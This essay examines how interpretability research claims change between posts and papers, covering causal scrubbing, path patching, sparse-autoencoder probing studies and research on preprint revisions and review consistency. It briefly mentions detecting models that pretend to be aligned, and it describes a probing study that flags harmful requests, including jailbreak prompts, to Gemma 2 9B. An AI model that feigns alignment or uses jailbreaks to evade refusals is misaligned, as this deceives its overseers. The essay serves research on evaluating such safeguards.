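Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable. If a component only checks whether a number is above 3, for example, its activation for 5 could replace its activation for 8 without changing the network's answer. The method makes random swaps of this kind throughout the network at the same time and measures how much worse the network performs.

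Suppose, adapting an example from the post, that a network reads three numbers and answers "true" or "false". According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D answers "true" if either check succeeds. Component C and the third number don't matter. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "true", a researcher would:

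1. Pick a random input for which D should give the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4). For this input, A's check should succeed and B's should fail.
2. Replace A's activation with the one it has for another input whose first number is above 3, such as (5, 1, 2).
3. Replace B's activation with the one it has for another input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 9).
4. Replace C's activation with the one it has for any input at all, such as (0, 7, 3).
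5. Let D compute an answer from these three activations, and compare it with "true".

The full procedure also scrambles the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore. If the explanation is right, the network still answers "true". If A instead checks whether the first number is above 6, its check fails for (5, 1, 2), and D wrongly answers "false".

After many such tests, the researcher compares the average loss with the network's normal loss. For one of their two networks, the authors turned this into a percentage:

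performance recovered = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after scrubbing) ÷ (loss with shuffled answers − normal loss)

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones taken from real inputs, whereas earlier researchers had often set activations to zero or to their average. A component may never produce a zero in normal use, so setting it to zero could make the network fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested.

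One network judged whether a string of brackets was balanced. The full explanation of it recovered 72 per cent of its performance, and two less detailed versions recovered 84 and 88 per cent. The other network could do induction, which means that after seeing "A B" in a text it tends to predict B when A comes up again. The simple explanation recovered 35 per cent of its performance. A revised explanation, which allowed for the network matching three consecutive tokens instead of one and included some other changes, recovered 86 per cent.

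The causal scrubbing post also listed ways in which a wrong explanation could score well. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. If one component of a network suppresses a heuristic, an explanation that omits that component can overstate how much the heuristic contributes. The researchers thought they could probably solve these problems by letting an adversary make the explanation more specific, and they expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of their future work.

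### From causal scrubbing to path patching

One of the eight, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, developed a simpler method with three other researchers at Redwood. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) described it as a special case of causal scrubbing. A path is a route that information can take from input to output, for instance through one attention head and then another. To use the method, a researcher lists the paths that matter, then has the network process one input along those paths and a second input along all the others. If the list is good enough, the network's output should hardly change.

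The name "path patching" came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, where it meant tracing the influence of one attention head on others. The causal scrubbing post credited three researchers on that project with strongly inspiring its work.

| | Causal scrubbing post | Path patching paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher specifies | Which parts matter and what each one represents | Which paths matter |
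| Inputs combined in one test | Up to 51 for the bracket network | Two |
| Main score | Change in the average loss | Average of the changes on each example |
| Text for the induction test | Web text where induction would probably help | Ordinary web text |
| Simple explanation of induction | 35% | 28.2% |
| Final explanation | 86% | 73.5% |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the scores, the text and the final explanations all differ. But the new score fixes a weakness in the post's measure. Suppose a network's loss is 1 on one example and 3 on another, and swapping activations changes these to 3 and 1. The average is 2 both times, so the explanation gets a perfect score on the post's measure even though it is wrong about both examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the losses example by example, which gives an average change of 2. The post's section on limitations doesn't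 mention this problem.

In other respects the paper is at least as cautious as the post. It warns that path patching can't reject every false explanation or prove a true one, and that a good score on one kind of text may not carry over to another. It also warns that a list of paths can be sufficient without being complete. If nine identical components decide something by majority vote, a list of any five will score perfectly. The paper doesn't need the post's warning about properties that occur together, because path patching makes no claim about what a component detects.

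The team also dropped the post's most ambitious suggestions. In 2022 they hoped that similar methods might help detect a model that only pretends to be aligned. The uses they propose in the 2023 paper are finding inputs that make a model fail and noticing when it starts to work differently, and they admit that they haven't shown that a good score helps with any practical task.

A later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), describes path patching as a method that can determine whether a path contributes to a behaviour, citing the 2022 and 2023 papers. It leaves out the method's limits and its connection to causal scrubbing.

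### A negative result from Google DeepMind

In the 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a task that matters to people outside interpretability. The task was detecting harmful requests to Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B, including requests with an added jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals.

The baseline was a linear probe, which adds up all the activations at one layer with a weight for each. The team compared it with probes that could use only a few of an autoencoder's latents. If those latents stood for meaningful concepts, a probe that relied on a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in its training data and do better on unfamiliar prompts. To test this, the team changed several things at once between the training examples and the final test:

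| | Training and validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | Two public datasets, one harmful and one harmless | Two other public datasets and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
| Harmless tasks built around harmful text | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms |

The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the first two sets and 0.999 on the final test. Probes with several latents came close on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

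The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered the probes' scores by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts. On the final test, it lowered them by 0.048, or by 0.039 when the team had fine-tuned the autoencoder on chat data. So the information the autoencoder discarded mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt.

The post's summary is harsher than its results. In the summary, Smith and colleagues say that probes with a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data, but in the results they write that the best single latent from a fine-tuned autoencoder came close to the linear probe in some cases. They also say in the summary that fitting the training data took about 20 latents, but report in the results that five or more largely closed the gap.

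Autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless datasets. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the probes, which probably helped the linear probe too.

The Google DeepMind team speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and it announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It planned to work on model diffing, model organisms of deception and reasoning models instead. In an earlier progress update, which also consisted of results below its bar for a paper, the team had named scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

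### The reviewed paper on the same question

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., ICML 2025) addresses nearly the same question using 113 datasets. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post, so the two results aren't fully independent.

The datasets covered tasks as different as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each one, the team found the latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They then asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would help a researcher who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one with the best validation score and uses it on new data. Choosing by validation score matters because a researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the one with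 the best test score will get some wins by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, the imagined researcher picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. Autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage with scarce data or unbalanced classes. They also gave none in direct comparisons with a linear probe on mislabelled training data and on test data of a different kind. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a near-perfect score of 0.99 in English, but its score fell to 0.64 on test prompts translated into French.

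Another of their experiments shows how much the baseline matters. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the baseline on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When the team let the probes use every token, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent once the baseline could use every token too.

The paper has much broader evidence than the post, but its authors drew narrower conclusions about what researchers should do:

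| Text | View of sparse autoencoders | Advice on priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed paper | No consistent advantage for probing; not "a wholesale critique" | Test interpretability methods against strong baselines |
| The same team's forum post | Not much evidence yet that current ones are useful | Find more successful uses to justify further work on them in their current form |
| DeepMind post | Unlikely to transform the field, but still useful for exploration | Work mostly on other things, at least for now |

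Kantamneni and colleagues call the advantages that earlier work had reported "illusory". But they describe their study as a single data point, and they say in the abstract that they can't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. The version in the ICML proceedings ends with the same sentence as the February preprint.

Their forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, is more personal. The two lead authors wrote that they had wanted autoencoders to outperform other methods, but that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. The DeepMind team went further than either text because it was explaining a decision about how to spend its own time. It based that decision on its probing results from one detection task, other groups' failed attempts, and known defects in autoencoders, and wrote that it wouldn't have changed course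 on the probing results alone.

### Comments, corrections, code and citations

Posts have no referees, so readers need other signs that somebody has checked them. Comments helped in both cases, mainly by testing the conclusions drawn from the results. Under the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right ones. One of the authors replied that his change of mind rested on many results, that his team disagreed about how much weight this one deserved, and that a large gap still counted against autoencoders.

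The reviewed paper drew a similar objection on the forum, where a reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* pointed out that the team had used the same layer for every task. The model might represent a concept clearly at one layer and poorly at another, and a dense probe would handle this better than a probe restricted to a few latents. The person who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted that it would make much difference. The objection seems fair because the team chose the layer where the baselines did best. It also applies to the published paper.

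Author corrections are easy to miss when they appear only in a post's comments. A few months after the causal scrubbing post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, commented that he most regretted thinking he knew what the percentages meant. He now found the explanations too incomplete to rely on, and didn't know whether they were good enough for work on alignment. He also gave typical scores as "numbers like 20% and 50%", well below most of those in the post, and didn't explain the difference. In a later comment, he wrote that the main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field. The post itself still contains the 2022 prediction that causal scrubbing would be central to the team's work.

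The DeepMind post also has mistakes that a copy editor would have caught. A later copy still contains two "TODO" notes in place of links, and a reader pointed out a wrong label in a figure caption.

Released code lets readers check a result. Redwood Research at first advised people to write their own code for causal scrubbing. One reader put together a basic version over a weekend. Another commenter used his own implementation to test explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic, the task in Nanda's grokking work, and reported that the explanations held up quite well. Redwood later released its software. Kantamneni and colleagues released code with their paper. Outsiders can't fully repeat the DeepMind comparison because one of the test datasets is internal to the company.

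Later citations are a weaker guide, since researchers can cite a method without using it. One author of ACDC, a method that automatically searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, wrote in the comments that causal scrubbing had inspired it. When a reader asked how the two methods were related, the ACDC team pointed to a new appendix in its paper. But Shlegeris thought few people had built on causal scrubbing, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. In August 2024, the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* reported that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations, the complaint that had prompted the post.

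The idea of testing explanations by swapping activations has a reviewed source. A commenter noticed that causal scrubbing was close to work at Stanford University, and later corrected his list of differences after writing a fuller comparison. The Stanford work led to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, submitted in January 2023, a month after the causal scrubbing post, and published in May 2025.

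## What studies of preprint revisions have counted

The projects in the earlier sections left unusually good records, and teams that keep good records may also revise more carefully than most. There are also too few of these projects to show how often authors strengthen, soften or drop a claim. Other researchers have counted such changes in much larger samples, but they compared earlier and later versions of papers, mostly outside AI. A few have also measured what happens during conference review.

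### Wording between arXiv versions

Tan and Lee (2014), in *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, started from the roughly 70,000 papers submitted to arXiv in 2011. Almost 40 per cent had more than one version, and the text of about 23,000 changed between the first version and the last. A program paired sentences in the first version with similar ones in the last.

To find out whether authors had made their statements stronger or weaker, Tan and Lee drew pairs at random from abstracts and introductions and paid crowd workers to compare them. The later sentence counted as stronger if it raised the degree of something, for instance from "better" to "best", if it added evidence, or if it made the work sound more impressive. Nine workers judged each of 500 pairs, and at least five of the nine agreed on 386:

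| Later sentence | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 194 | 50% |
| Weaker | 93 | 24% |
| No change in strength | 99 | 26% |

On these figures, authors strengthen a sentence about twice as often as they weaken it, but the labels are not very reliable. Agreement among the workers over all 500 pairs was only 0.24 out of a possible 1. The workers also tended to mistake detail for strength, although the instructions told them not to. In one pair, the authors changed "data from numerics and experiments" to a longer phrase that mentioned only "one experimental data set", and most workers called the new sentence stronger because it was more specific. In another, the authors added a condition to a mathematical result that made it cover fewer cases, and most workers again chose "stronger".

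Both of these revisions narrow the scope of a claim. If the workers made the same mistake often, the true share of weaker sentences is higher than 24 per cent, but finding out how much higher would require labelling the pairs again. The workers also saw only sentences that had a close match in the other version, so they did not see claims that the authors had deleted or rewritten beyond recognition.

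Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) counted deleted and added sentences as well as rephrased ones. Their collection, arXivEdits, contains 1,790 versions of 751 papers, which they drew at random from papers with more than one version and then filtered for readable text. Between one version and the next, authors rephrased 17,755 sentences, deleted 17,315, added 25,229 and left 95,110 unchanged. Rephrased sentences, the kind that Tan and Lee studied, were less than a third of the changes.

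Most revisions were mild. In papers with exactly two versions, authors changed a median of 19 per cent of the sentences. Papers with more versions were more likely to have had a major revision, and 3.7 per cent of papers ended up almost completely rewritten. Authors tended to rephrase sentences near the beginning of a paper and to add or delete them further on, so a reader who compares only abstracts will miss many of the additions and deletions.

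Two trained annotators also labelled the purpose of 2,122 edits in 1,000 rephrased sentences:

| Purpose of the edit | Share |
|---|---|
| Updating the content | 28.8% |
| Improving the language | 28.6% |
| Correcting grammar or typos | 25.4% |
| Adjusting the format | 17.2% |

More than 40 per cent of the edits in arXivEdits were corrections of grammar or format, which rarely affect a claim. The language category includes edits that made a description more accurate or specific, 11.5 per cent of the total. These probably include both added hedges and corrections that made a claim bolder. The content category combines new facts with deleted ones. arXivEdits therefore shows how much authors change and roughly why, but not whether their claims became stronger or weaker. About 70 per cent of its papers are in physics.

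### Conclusions between preprint and journal article

The best counts of changed conclusions come from biology and medicine. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared 184 preprints with the journal articles they became. The preprints came from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which do for biology and medicine what arXiv does for physics and computing, and all of them had reached a journal by the end of April 2020. Roughly half were about COVID-19. Four annotators compared the abstracts:

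| Change in the abstract | Not about COVID-19 | About COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| Minor change to a main conclusion, including softening or strengthening it | About 57% | About 59% |
| Major change to a main conclusion | 7.2% | 17.2% |

Only one of the 184 articles contradicted its preprint. Brierley and colleagues concluded that preprints mostly hold up, and that the main conclusions of 93 per cent of the articles on other subjects did not change. These results depend on what counts as a change. On their scale, softening a conclusion is a minor change. That would include Turner's team writing that activation addition only "sometimes" preserves a model's performance, though that word matters to anyone planning to use the method. The team also withdrew its state-of-the-art claim, which would count as a contradiction, the rarest category.

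The experiments changed less than the wording. In more than 75 per cent of the articles, the figures and tables were the same as in the preprint or only rearranged, while about 23 per cent had significant content added or removed.

Brierley and colleagues also found that text-comparison software is unreliable for detecting changes in meaning. Some abstracts had many altered words but the same conclusions, and others had a major change in very few words. Klein and colleagues had earlier compared arXiv and bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and concluded that papers change "very little". Their study measured textual similarity, so it could have missed a change in meaning made by adding or removing a word like "sometimes".

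The sample contains only preprints that journals accepted quickly, with a median wait of 19 days for COVID-19 papers and 101 days for the others. Brierley and colleagues also warn that they did not measure the effect of peer review. Some authors post a preprint after answering one set of reviewers, and others revise in response to comments from a colleague or reader.

A second study, *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, found more change. It covers 139 studies that had several preprint versions, a preprint and a journal article, or both. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24 per cent of them. The results changed in 30 per cent, and in 21 per cent the change was important, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or that a p-value crossed 0.05. A third of the changes in results came with a change in sample size,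 which suggests that some authors had posted before they finished collecting data. That makes these preprints more like forum posts than the ones in Brierley's study.

Authors can describe their methods better and still make the same claims. According to Brierley and colleagues, Carneiro and colleagues scored the methods sections of preprints and journal articles by hand and found a modest but statistically significant improvement in the journal versions. Brierley and colleagues also cite a study by Kataoka of randomised trials related to COVID-19, which found more spin, meaning positive language about results that were not statistically significant, in the preprints. This suggests that claims soften after review, whereas Tan and Lee's workers saw more strengthening. The two studies differ in field and method, and added detail is less likely to be mistaken for a change in spin than for a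 stronger claim.

### Reviewers' comments and the edits that followed

To learn why a text changed, researchers need its reviews as well as its versions, and OpenReview has both for some conferences. In 42 reviews of computer science papers, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023, *ARIES*) marked 196 comments that asked for something an edit could provide. One team member then compared the papers before and after review, using the authors' replies as a guide.

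The authors had addressed 78 per cent of the comments. They edited the text in response to 43 per cent, and another 7 per cent led to changes that the extracted text didn't show, such as a new figure. They answered 28 per cent only in their reply to the reviewer, so someone who reads only the paper won't see those answers.

D'Arcy and colleagues sorted 182 of the comments by what the reviewer wanted:

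| Request | Share of comments | Addressed in the revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a detail of the method or finding | 42% | 39% |
| Compare with a baseline | 14% | 32% |
| Report another metric or analysis | 10% | 39% |
| Remove something, such as a misleading claim | 8% | 50% |
| Apply the method to another task or dataset | 8% | 33% |
| Use an existing method to improve the new one | 8% | 33% |
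| Define a term | 7% | 47% |
| Discuss a related paper | 7% | 67% |

Requests for a baseline made up 14 per cent of comments, and a review contained between four and five comments on average, so there was more than one such request for every two reviews. Authors met about a third of them. D'Arcy and colleagues think requests for new experiments were met least often because they took the most work. Reviewers asked authors to remove something only about 15 times, so the 50 per cent in that row represents seven or eight decisions.

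Authors mostly responded by adding text. Of the edits that followed a comment, 71 per cent only added words and 2 per cent only deleted them, though these figures are rough because the published percentages for the different kinds of edit add up to more than 100. Across the larger set of revised papers, however, authors cut about one in seven of the changed paragraphs completely. The two figures for cuts use different units, but the gap suggests that authors often cut material for their own reasons, such as space, rather than because a reviewer objected. The sparse autoencoder team's missing claim about BatchTopK, which the team had published separately, looks like a cut of this kind.

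In building ARIES, D'Arcy and colleagues also left out papers whose authors uploaded no revision after the reviews, which probably makes authors look more responsive than they are. Matching comments to edits takes about half an hour per review, and there is little other work of this kind. *Metag* (2026), a newer dataset of reviews and revisions, lists ARIES as its closest predecessor.

### How much depends on the reviewers

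In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent.

A comparison with chance helps to interpret this. The committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average. If each had picked papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on

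2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent

so real reviewing removed about a third of the disagreement expected from a lottery. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent, where a lottery would have rejected 77.3 per cent. A smaller experiment in 2014, with 166 papers, gave similar results even though the conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021.

Afterwards the organisers showed the chairs responsible for these papers what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. Authors whose paper went only to the committee that missed the problem would have had no prompt to correct the claim. The organisers received feedback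 on only 99 of the 203 papers, so it's hard to say how common such misses are.

The experiment measured decisions, not the text of the papers. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept, which may have affected the rate of disagreement.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of how often two review committees disagree about the same paper. Huang estimated this rate for ICLR from public scores on 36,113 papers between 2017 and 2025. A statistical model separated each paper's quality from the noise in reviewers' scores, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years.

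When Huang tested the model against NeurIPS 2021, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement among papers that were not withdrawn, but the actual figure was 26.6 per cent. The model probably overstates how consistent reviewing is because the public scores are final, set after reviewers read each other's opinions. Huang calls the headline numbers exploratory, and the experiments deserve more weight.

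In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) saved the scores for ICLR 2024 and 2025 before authors replied, so they could see what the replies changed. Their data covers more than 19,000 papers.

| Review score after the rebuttal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Higher | 17% | 23% |
| Lower | 1% | 1% |

Small changes still mattered for papers near the borderline. ICLR accepts roughly 30 per cent of papers, and almost a fifth of the papers ranked in the top 30 per cent before the replies had fallen out of it afterwards.

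Kargaran and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reviewers' complaints. The most common complaints about experiments were weak or missing baselines, too few datasets and missing ablations, which are much the same faults that Nanda tells authors to look for. Scores tended to rise when replies offered evidence and to stay the same when replies were vague. These are correlations, and better papers may have had better evidence to offer.

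None of this shows how the claims changed. A reviewer can raise a score after a good explanation in the authors' reply, and authors can add baselines without changing any reviewer's score.

### Why these counts may not apply to posts

None of these studies sampled forum posts or gave separate figures for MATS projects. ICLR accepted the paper by Leask and colleagues in 2025, so it should be in that year's ICLR data, but only as one of 11,672 papers.

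A biomedical preprint is usually a complete manuscript. In a survey that Brierley and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of bioRxiv authors said they had posted before receiving reviews from their first-choice journal, so many preprints are probably close to the text that the first reviewers read. A forum post may describe a few weeks of work on one small model, and its claims would probably change more on the way to a preprint than a preprint's claims do on the way to a journal. But some posts, such as the emergent misalignment post, are extracts from a finished paper, and their claims would hardly change. An average across all posts would therefore depend heavily on the proportion of each kind.

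New evidence also takes less time to gather in machine learning. A team that studies small language models can often add another model in days, whereas adding another group of patients or animals may take months. That delay may partly explain why the figures in Brierley's sample changed so little. The author lists also stayed the same in more than 85 per cent of the pairs. Most of the alignment projects described earlier gained authors between post and paper, and the new authors often brought new experiments or a different idea of what the paper was about.

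The NeurIPS and ICLR figures describe conference review, so they can't explain why a claim changed before the authors had submitted anything.

Counting only posts that later became papers could make posts look more reliable than they are. Authors are less likely to write a paper about a result that failed when they checked it, so the count would leave out many of the failed claims.

### A count that would cover posts

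A small team could do such a count with public material. It should draw a random sample of posts that report experiments, for example from 2022 to 2025, and search for a later preprint by the same authors. Starting with posts rather than papers would also let the team learn how many posts never became papers. For MATS, it could start with a list of one year's projects, if the programme were willing to share it.

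A team comparing posts with the later papers would need each post's original wording, which the Wayback Machine often has, and the first and latest arXiv versions of each paper. For ICLR papers, it could add the submitted version, because OpenReview keeps the archived abstracts and PDFs public, as Kargaran and colleagues point out.

Coders would copy up to three main claims from the title and summary of the post, and up to three from the title and abstract of the preprint, then match them. An unmatched claim would count as dropped or added. For matched claims they would record three things:

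| | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fewer models or tasks, or a new condition | More models or tasks, or a condition removed |
| Strength | "Reliably" becomes "sometimes" | "May" becomes "does" |
| Evidence | An experiment withdrawn or a result that got worse | More models, random seeds, baselines or ablations |

The most useful number would be the share of claims that became broader or stronger while the evidence stayed the same, but no study described here measured it.

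The coders should know machine learning, since Tan and Lee's workers often read a narrower claim as a stronger one. Two people should code every pair independently after practising on a shared set, as Brierley and colleagues recommend from their own experience. Removing the formatting and shuffling the order would help hide which version came first, though a phrase like "in this post" could still reveal it.

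A language model could do a first pass at coding the revisions. In a 2023 test by D'Arcy and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 at matching reviewers' comments to edits, while a human expert scored 71. Current models would probably do much better, but the team would still need to check them against a hand-coded sample.

If each coder needs two hours for a post and its paper, two coders would need 400 hours to code 100 pairs, about three times what Rice and Manheim spent converting a single post. If seven of the 100 pairs had a major change, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 14 per cent. That sample would be large enough to tell whether posts change about as often as Brierley's preprints or several times as often, but too small to compare one conference with another.
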